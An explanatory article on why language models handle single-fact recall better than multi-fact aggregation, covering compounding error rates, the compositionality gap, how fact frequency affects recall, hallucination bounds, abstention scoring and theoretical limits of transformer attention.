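# Why language models recall single facts better than they aggregate many, and how the gap is measured

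## Recalling one fact, chaining two and aggregating many

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. These models are good at recalling a fact that some document states outright, such as the capital of a country. They are often worse when no document states the answer and they have to build it from two facts, or from two hundred. This difference is hard to measure because a wrong total can come from combining the facts badly or from missing one of them, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

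A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in response to the model's mistakes on examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Given a prompt, the network runs once from input to output and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

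Each of those runs is a forward pass. The model writes nothing down during a pass, so it can combine facts within one only in its internal numbers. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That spreads a question over many passes, and in later passes the model can read what it wrote in earlier ones.

### Where the facts are

A fact the model needs may be in its weights, in the prompt, or in an external collection that must be searched first. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these parametric, contextual and external memory, and adds a fourth kind for records of earlier sessions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same three-way split but calls the prompt "working memory".

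In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in a collection and adds them to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on whether such passages are external or contextual memory. A workable rule is to treat a passage as external memory until the search finds it and as contextual memory from then on. This separates failures in which the search misses the passage from those in which the model misreads it. To test the weights alone, testers run a closed-book test, in which the model has no documents, search or other tools. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce under those conditions. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking a model the same questions closed-book and with retrieval, so that testers don't mistake a lack of information for a lack of ability.

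### Twenty notices, four questions

Suppose twenty English towns each publish a notice naming the town's mayor and the mayor's birthplace. One notice reads, "The mayor of Tarnbridge is Ilse Brandt, who was born in Graz, Austria." Six of the mayors were born abroad, but that number appears in none of the notices.

Answering "Who is the mayor of Tarnbridge?" takes single-fact recall. If f(s, r) is the value that a relation r assigns to a subject s, the answer is f(Tarnbridge, mayor), which is Ilse Brandt. Only one of the twenty notices is needed to find it.

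The question "Where was the mayor of Tarnbridge born?" chains two lookups. The output of the first becomes the subject of the second, written as f(f(s, r1), r2), where r1 is "mayor" and r2 is "birthplace". Brandt is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question leaves out. The first lookup has to finish before the second can start, because the second needs Brandt as its subject. The Tarnbridge notice makes this easy by putting both facts in one sentence. The question would be harder if the notice named only the mayor and the birthplace appeared in a biography published somewhere else.

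In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) built questions of this harder kind from invented facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is in which city Russ's spouse was born. They asked it in two ways. In one, the model reasons step by step, so it writes Hay's name before it gives the city. In the other, it must reply with only the city, so any use of Hay has to take place inside the network.

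To answer the question "How many of the twenty mayors were born abroad?", let r stand for "birthplace of the mayor", which is in every notice. The answer is g applied to the list f(s_1, r), f(s_2, r), ..., f(s_20, r), where g counts the places outside England. The formula is usually written with a set of values, but a list is safer because two mayors born in Graz must both count. Other choices of g give an average, a ranking, the most common birthplace or the full list, and these are all aggregation too. Such questions are common in office work, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gives the example "How many contracts expire this quarter?"

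*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a test of aggregation over long texts, splits the work of counting into finding the relevant items, classifying each one and combining the results. For the mayors, the model has to find twenty notices, decide that Graz is abroad and Leeds is not, and keep a tally. Each decision is easy on its own. A search that returns only the ten best-matching notices will usually be enough for the Tarnbridge question, but it makes an exact count of all twenty impossible.

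The share of mayors born abroad can be written as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, where Y is being born abroad and X is the group of mayors in question. For all twenty mayors, the share is 6/20, or 30%. If eight of the towns are on the coast and four of their mayors were born abroad, then P(born abroad | coastal town) is 50%.

With all the notices at hand, a share is one count divided by another. But people more often ask about a population that nobody has listed for the model, such as all the mayors in England. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) calls knowledge about such populations probabilistic, as opposed to factual, and introduces a benchmark for it. Its example is a 45-year-old woman, a non-smoker with a body mass index of 29, who asks for her baseline probability of having diabetes. Knowing single facts such as the capital of England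 doesn't help answer her, and individual patients' stories help only if something has turned them into a rate.

Knowing a probability is also different from calculating correctly with supplied probabilities. If a model is told that 30% of the mayors were born abroad and that half of those speak German, it can find the share who were born abroad and speak German, 15%, with one multiplication. It could do this without knowing how many real mayors were born abroad, or it could have the real figure in its weights and get the multiplication wrong. Plečko and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier studies, which supplied tables of probabilities and checked the models' inferences. Their own questions test whether a model has the true figures.

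### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gives the right birthplace 95% of the time, and a user asks it for all twenty. If a mistake on one mayor makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a perfect list is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

So a model that looks excellent on single questions gets the list wrong nearly two times in three, without having failed at combining anything.

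*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general form. With N steps and an error rate ε at each, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). This requires that the errors are independent and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right.

The expected number of errors is εN. Success rates of about 36% or 37% keep appearing in this literature because the examples often have an εN close to 1. Twenty facts at a 5% error rate give one expected error. So do a hundred tokens at 1%, the case that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticizes, where the success rate is 37%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates a 36% success rate for a puzzle solution of 1,023 moves with an error rate of one in a thousand. To get all twenty facts right 90% of the time, a model needs about 99.5% accuracy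 on each.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. A model with 95% average accuracy could get every item wrong in one list out of twenty and make no other mistakes, in which case 95% of its lists would be correct. It could also make exactly one mistake in every list of twenty items, and then no list would be correct. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* treats the formula as an upper bound, on the grounds that correlated errors can only lower the success rate. That seems wrong if ε is an average over all attempts, because clustered errors leave more attempts with no errors.

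Actual models don't follow the formula well. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models simple operations to repeat N times without tools, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. If errors were independent, accuracy would decline exponentially as N grew, but it departed from that curve in all 19 pairings of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for a while and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps, so the error rate per step must rise as the task gets longer.

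*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes the opposite objection. Models write many coherent pages, which would be nearly impossible if every token had the same chance of error, and they often correct themselves partway through. The two objections concern different tasks and could both be right. Either way, 0.95^20 is a useful baseline for comparing results, but it poorly predicts how a particular model will perform.

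Counts need a further adjustment because errors can cancel. If a model lists one foreign-born mayor as English-born and one English-born mayor as foreign-born, its count of foreign-born mayors is still six. In the worst case, every mistake changes whether a mayor is counted as foreign-born. With independent errors at 5%, the count is then right about 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the full list. In practice the count should be right more often, since some mistakes, such as giving Leeds instead of York as a birthplace, don't affect it. Errors that do affect the count tend to bias it upward, because fourteen mayors could be wrongly counted as foreign-born and only six could be wrongly counted as English-born. The average count in this worst case is 6.4.

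The scoring rule also matters. Bertsch and colleagues give a numerical answer 0.75^d points when it is off by d. If the correct count is six mayors, an answer of seven earns 0.75 and an answer of nine earns 0.42, whereas exact-match scoring would give both zero.

So a correct count doesn't show that the model had all twenty facts, and a wrong count could come from missing facts or from miscounting. Published scores are ambiguous in the same way. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, the best model scored 92.3% on questions about a single document and 75.5% on aggregation questions, with 128,000 tokens of text in the prompt. The drop may reflect a weakness at aggregating, but independent errors at the single-document rate would also account for all of it if the typical aggregation question needed three or four facts (0.923^3 is 79% and 0.923^4 is 73%).

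*ListQA* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models lack the facts they need. It tests 34 models on questions whose answers are lists, and in standard use, without documents, the best model scored below 37%. Supplying the right source (oracle context) added between 34 and 65 points. Most of the apparent difficulty with lists therefore came from not having the facts that belonged in them. This conclusion is tentative because *ListQA* checks its reference answers against a Wikipedia table, and a model given such a table may have little left to combine.

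### The aggregation gap

The way around the problem is to test the ingredients separately. Each chained or aggregated question breaks down into component questions, the single-fact questions whose answers go into it. For the mayors there are twenty. A tester asks all of them, keeps only those aggregate questions for which the model got every component right, and measures how often it still gets the final answer wrong:

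aggregation gap = P(final answer wrong | every component answer right)

Suppose a model attempts 100 counts. It has every component right for 36 of them but gets only 27 of those 36 counts right, so the gap is 9/36, or 25%. The raw score could be 27% or 50%, depending on how often errors happen to cancel in the other 64 counts, but the gap would be the same.

For two-hop questions, the measure is called the compositionality gap, a term that *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) takes from Press and colleagues (2023). Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. For people whose facts the training text had only stated one at a time, the models, answering in one forward pass, got about 97% of single-fact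 questions right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Independent errors would predict 0.97^2, or about 94%, on two-hop questions, so compounding single-fact errors can't explain the drop to 1%.

The product rule can also mislead in the other direction. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) wrote 50 two-step chains of invented facts into a model with 124 million parameters. The model answered 26% of the two-hop questions, close to the 25% predicted by multiplying the two single-fact success rates, and the paper concludes that the model retrieved facts individually rather than composing them. But a model that carried out both lookups would also score the product of the two rates. A better reason for doubt is that the model also gave the written answers to questions with mismatched subjects 15% of the time, so some of the 26% is probably accidental. The two-hop success rate on chains where the model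 recalled both single facts correctly would be more informative than either average.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports that conditional rate as a success rate instead of a failure rate. Its "latent composability" is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets right with no intermediate text, among those where it answers both single-fact questions correctly. The gap is the remaining share. The paper also excludes questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a common country, without combining the facts. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, scored 7.6%, a gap of about 92%. With a chain of thought it scored 92.8%, a gap of about 7%. A figure for the gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could write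 out its steps.

Two models' gaps are hard to compare because each gap covers only the questions whose component facts that model knows. If one model knows facts only about famous people, its gap covers only questions about them. A better-informed model is also tested on questions about obscure people and may look worse as a result. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions where all of them know both facts. A carefully matched test set builds in the same kind of control from the start.

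## How a model stores and recalls a single stated fact

A model can fail to recall a single fact either because it never stored the fact or because it stored it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a designed experiment.

### Why wording matters as well as repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. They gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and used a program to write these up as a six-sentence biography, always in the same order. One of them starts, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Inventing the people let the researchers control which questions about them the model saw in training. A model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have seen that same question in its training text.

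They trained a small model from scratch with 540 passes over all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

The model had memorized the biographies. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model over five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Rewording alone gave 41%, and putting the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

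To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li took the network's internal activations partway through a biography and trained a simple classifier on them to predict facts that the text had not yet reached. With one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was about 2% until the words immediately before the employer's name, when it rose to nearly 100%. The model had therefore tied "Meta Platforms" to all the preceding text, including the date, city, university and major. A question supplies only the person's name, which is not enough for the model to recall the employer. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every fact as soon as the person's name had appeared.

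The facts in each biography were independent except for work city, which followed from the employer. In the less varied biographies, the model tended to link the city to the company rather than to the person, and it did worst on questions about the city. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of the biographies in which no fact follows from another, so a right answer has to come from recall rather than reasoning.

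The 9.7% figure does not predict how commercial models perform. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. However, four fifths of the training entries in that experiment were questions. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. Real training text describes celebrities many times, which may make facts about everyone else easier to retrieve.

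### How often a fact has to appear

In real text, facts that appear more often also appear in more varied forms. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters (weights) on the text. The labels include indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills.

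The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of a right answer, better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, which earlier studies had used. The models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test made up mostly of obscure facts, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Frequency didn't fully determine which facts a model could recall, however. Between one saved version of the largest model and the next, the model learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. It recalled very frequent facts better when the text spelled out both names instead of writing "he" or "the 47th president".

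Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight smaller models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contain both subject and answer. The models scored 26% to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79% to 89% on the rest. The study also fits a curve for the chance of a right answer after x appearances:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each appearance of a fact. The best of the eight models had an α of 0.12, so a tenfold increase in appearances removes roughly a quarter of its remaining errors. The curve predicts that this model's accuracy will be 34% after ten appearances, 49% after a hundred and 62% after a thousand. The model correctly recalled 85% of the facts that appeared more than 1,024 times, so the curve underestimates accuracy on common facts.

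The two studies had different results on which facts a larger model recalls better. In *LMEnt*, larger models did better on pairs that appear together in at least 100 passages, but only a little better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When they increased the model's size from 208 to 360 million parameters and kept the same design, the score rose by 3.6 points on the rarer facts and fell by 3.3 points on the frequent ones.

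The tests may explain this. Christoph and colleagues supplied a set of possible answers and checked which one the model rated most likely, so a weak association could be enough to pick the right one. In that test, the frequent facts also left little room for improvement. The *LMEnt* models had to produce the answer themselves. Larger models may learn rare facts well enough to recognize an answer but not to produce it.

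### Facts that appear once or never

Some errors would remain even if a model remembered everything it read. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has had only its main training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

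Suppose the text contains N statements of this kind, and call a statement a singleton if it is the only one about its subject. Let sr be the number of singletons divided by N, and let E be the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 million of 100 million statements are singletons, the limit is 20% minus 0.5 percentage points, 1.5 percentage points and δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero.

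A model could remember all 20 million singletons perfectly and the limit would still hold, because the errors behind it come from facts the model never saw. The singletons are used to estimate how common those unseen facts are. The method relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements are about people who come up only once, then about a fifth of further statements from the same source should be about people who haven't come up at all. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, with a one in 365 chance of being right.

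The model could also decline to guess, which affects its miscalibration, δ. This is the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to its likelier responses and how often such responses occur in the training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because the text is full of people stating birthdays with confidence. The main training pushes δ towards zero. Later training can raise it by teaching the model to abstain, so the limit doesn't bind finished products. The limit is also weaker where facts follow a pattern. Birthplaces are easier to guess than birthdays, since a mayor called Ilse Brandt is more likely than most to come from Austria.

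### Facts that are stored but out of reach

Outsiders cannot inspect the training text of a commercial model, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only the models' behavior to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the text of an article up to the point just before the answer. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's attempts were right on at least one of these two tasks. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two were different wordings of a direct question, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were wordings of the reverse question, such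 as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model passed all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% or 12% when they could generate a chain of thought first.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one question in two, but as recalled only if it passes four in four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would count as having encoded 99% of the facts and as recalling only 66%. Context of about a hundred words may also help a model work out an answer it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Still, on direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9%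 of the facts it had encoded, so strict scoring doesn't explain all of the recall failures.

The failures were concentrated in rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In the largest models, then, rarity seems to affect mainly retrieval. Small models lack many of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the smallest, had failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

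Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5's recall dropped to 74% on reverse questions, but none of the 13 models did notably worse on them when choosing from a list of answers. Models seem to store the link in both directions but recall it less reliably in reverse.

Thinking helps models answer these questions, which is surprising because the questions need no reasoning. In the models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored. A model that has encoded a fact has probably encoded related ones too, and may sometimes infer the answer from those, but for single facts their explanation is simpler. A tester measuring the aggregation gap who lets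 a model think about the component questions but demands an immediate total will therefore count some failures of recall as failures of aggregation.

### Scoring guesses and abstentions

Tests in the style of OpenAI's SimpleQA ask short questions with one correct answer and count "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined instead scored each answer only as right or wrong. Under that rule, a model with a 1% chance of being right should still guess, because "I don't know" gets no credit.

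Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the model loses nine points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 90%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. According to the firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without tools. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage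 of right ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

These measures can differ widely, as the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. From the definitions of these measures, we can work out that Fable 5.1 gets 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and leaves about 10 without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 36.

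Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's hallucination rate was 59%. This rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

A model's readiness to guess can change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, on the earlier version of the test, which had easier questions. When someone builds a total from recalled facts, the model's readiness to guess matters more than a few points of accuracy, because the user can see that the count is incomplete if the model leaves one of the twenty mayors blank but won't notice an invented birthplace.

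In all these tests, the answer is stated in some document in connection with its subject. Training can associate "Graz" with "Ilse Brandt" because the two appear together, and further appearances tend to strengthen the association. But the number of mayors born abroad, six, never appears in a notice next to anything the question mentions, so there is no association to strengthen and no opening text that could prompt the model to give the number.

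## What one pass through a transformer can combine

Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which information moves between tokens only through attention, an operation that computes weighted averages. A weighted average can carry one fact across a long prompt almost unchanged, but it carries a thousand facts at once poorly.

### Attention as an average

Inside a transformer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vectors of all tokens so far and turns the comparisons into weights r_i1, r_i2 and so on, which are positive and add up to one. Its output is

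y_i = r_i1 v_1 + r_i2 v_2 + ... + r_ii v_i

where v_j is a vector that the head computes from token j. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

This works well for looking up a single fact. To find the mayor of Tarnbridge, an attention head can put nearly all its weight on the token that holds her name. The average is then almost equal to that token's vector, however long the prompt is.

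To count items, an attention head has to spread its weight across them. Suppose earlier layers have marked each of n mayors with a 1 if born abroad and a 0 if not, and a head gives all of them equal weight. If k were born abroad, the head outputs k/n. With 20 mayors, the output is 0.30 if six were born abroad and 0.35 if seven were. The outputs for neighboring counts differ by 1/n, so with 1,000 mayors the difference is only 0.001.

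Many models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. There, 700/1,000 and 701/1,000 both round to 0.699, and about four neighboring counts share each value. Values are closer together near zero, so counts up to about 250 still get separate values.

This limit applies to one number in one head, and a real network has many numbers and many heads. Ten heads could each average over a hundred mayors, where the difference is a manageable 0.01, and later layers could add up the results. A network could also keep the coarse part of a count in one number and the remainder in another.

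Averaging also discards the number of items averaged. Six mayors out of twenty and twelve out of forty both give 0.30, so the model can state the share from the average alone but needs the total from another source to state the count. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, measured a related effect in Google's Gemma 7B. They gave it a string of ones, then the same string with one more, and compared the vectors from which it predicts its answer. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. Strings of varied digits stayed distinguishable at greater lengths.

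### When a transformer can count

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, consider a transformer that must report how often the last token of a text occurs in that text. Whether it can do this depends on the number of dimensions in each token's vector, d, and the vocabulary size, m (the number of different tokens that could occur).

If the number of dimensions d is at least the number of distinct tokens m, every token can have its own dimension. The average over the text is then a histogram, so one layer with one head is enough to count tokens. If m is at least 2d, tokens must share dimensions, and occurrences of one add to the apparent count of another. For some texts of length n, this method's error is at least proportional to √n.

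Another method works with far fewer dimensions. The head gives weight only to copies of the token being counted, so if there are c copies, each has a weight of 1/c. The feed-forward network then has to turn 1/c back into c. To do this, it must distinguish very close values, since 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of the feed-forward network must grow in proportion to n.

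They also prove a bound for any number of layers L. For some text of N + 1 tokens,

error ≥ N/2 − (H K1 K2)^L × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where H is the number of heads, R limits the size of the token vectors, and K1 and K2 limit how much attention and the feed-forward networks can magnify a difference. When many tokens share few dimensions, two of them must have nearly the same vector. A text with N copies of one, ending in either the same token or its near twin, has two possible correct counts that differ by N. A network that magnifies differences too little can't produce both.

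The bound becomes stricter as the vocabulary grows and looser as dimensions are added. (The paper's commentary on the formula incorrectly describes m^(1/d) as approaching 1 as m grows, but the paper's conclusion stands.) For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. At N = 1,000, the bound rules out nothing once (H K1 K2)^L × R exceeds about 1.4, which it easily will in a network with many heads and layers. The bound constrains narrow networks far more than commercial models.

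The experiments fit this interpretation. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions to count tokens in texts 50 to 200 tokens long. As the vocabulary size grew beyond the number of dimensions, the error rose to the level expected from always guessing the average count. Extra layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it.

### Composing two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit on chaining. Suppose a prompt lists the mayors of n towns, then the birthplaces of n people, and then asks where the mayor of Tarnbridge was born. Call the first list g and the second f, so that the answer is f(g(x)). A single attention layer has H heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. It cannot answer reliably if

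H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer's probability of error, averaged over random lists and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows the mayors, Faye knows the birthplaces, and Xavier knows which town the question is about. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can simply send the name Ilse Brandt, but Faye doesn't know whose birthplace Xavier needs, so her message has to include everyone's.

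With n people and n possible birthplaces, there are n^n possible lists, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, two lists must produce the same message. Those lists give different birthplaces for at least one person, and if that person is the mayor, Xavier can't know the answer.

Faye, Grace and Xavier can compute an attention layer's output through a conversation of this kind. Each head's output is a weighted sum of vectors divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. For each head, Faye can therefore send d numbers for her part of the weighted sum and one for her part of the sum of the weights, which comes to H(d + 1)p bits over all heads. Xavier adds the parts and divides to get the layer's answer. If that answer were reliably right, Faye would have conveyed her list in fewer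 bits than it requires.

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Faye's message has about 66,000 bits, and the theorem applies when there are roughly 5,300 people or more. At 10,000 people it guarantees an error rate of at least 17%, and this lower bound never exceeds one third.

However, this doesn't quite show that chaining is harder than lookup. Peng and colleagues remark that the same argument covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. In a single layer, the vector at the question mark contains nothing about Einstein yet, so it can't be used to search for him. A second layer fixes that. The theorem limits how many lookups can happen in sequence, and a chained question needs one more than a simple question.

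Yehudai and colleagues use a similar argument for counting how often a text's most frequent token appears. A single layer can compute this count only if d × H × p is at least proportional to the smaller of m and n. They note that the argument doesn't apply to deeper networks, where later layers can use partial results from all n positions.

### More layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extend the composition result to deeper networks. They prove that L layers cannot compose L functions if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt, but that a small network with L + 1 layers can. This is the first proof of such a limit for several layers that does not rely on an unproven conjecture.

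The theorem implies almost nothing about prompts of realistic length. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with the heads in the example above, the theorem starts to apply at 2^4096 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is more cautious and calls it unknown whether the bottleneck matters for benchmark prompts of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

Other architectures have similar limits. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the one-layer argument to state-space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers networks that surround one attention layer with recurrent layers, which also carry a summary forward. The proven minimum capacity for these hybrid networks falls from the order of n log n to √n, but nobody has shown that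 √n is enough.

### Why actual models miscount

A transformer's fixed depth does not by itself prevent it from counting. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit with a fixed number of layers, including gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. One such gate is enough to decide whether most of a thousand reviews are positive, yet this task is difficult for actual models.

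Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suggest that the problem is how much information models can move accurately between tokens. They split a prompt in two at an arbitrary point and consider how much information the second part needs from the first. A lookup needs one token, while a majority question needs a running tally, which takes about log₂ n bits for n items, or 10 bits for 1,000. In their tests, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without reasoning mostly did well on tasks that need a fixed amount of information, but at a length of 200 they did no better than guessing on tasks where the amount grows with the input. The models were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

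Ten bits is very little for vectors with thousands of numbers, so if bandwidth is the cause, trained models must be using only a small part of what the architecture allows. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know why.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. They made 12 pairings, each comparing a model with and without reasoning. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Rounding can't explain this drop, because with twenty records even a plain average would change by 0.05 per record, over ten times the bfloat16 step. The researchers also examined the internals of two of the models on texts of about 10,000 tokens. In one, Qwen3-8B, the relevant attention heads spread their weight over most of the records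 at once. The vectors at the records contained a running count, but so imprecisely that a simple classifier read the right number only 46% of the time.

Sometimes a model represents the correct count internally but still gives the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, although a simple readout could recover the correct count from every layer after the first input stage. A feed-forward block near the end of the network overwrote that count.

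### What written steps change

A chain of thought lets Xavier reply to Faye. Once the model has written "Ilse Brandt", the name is part of the input, and in the next pass a head can use it to search the birthplaces. Faye then needs to send only one birthplace. With 10,000 people, that takes about 13 bits instead of 133,000.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a single layer with L written steps can perform the composition that L layers cannot perform without written steps. Schnabel and colleagues prove that, with written steps, two bits and three tokens crossing the cut are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve, although this may take an impractical number of steps.

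He and colleagues tested whether the content of the intermediate steps matters by removing that content. They trained small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Once the sequence is long enough, a single pass can do no better than guess. Models that wrote down the running result were right at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that result. Replacing it with filler text cannot help on such a task, because filler carries no information from one pass to the next.

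For counting, Shan and colleagues found that reasoning let models attend to one record at a time. The same kind of classifier then identified the running count correctly 98% of the time. The models' accuracy rose by 28 to 63 points, depending on the model, but still fell when many records were spread over a long text, because each retrieval could introduce an error.

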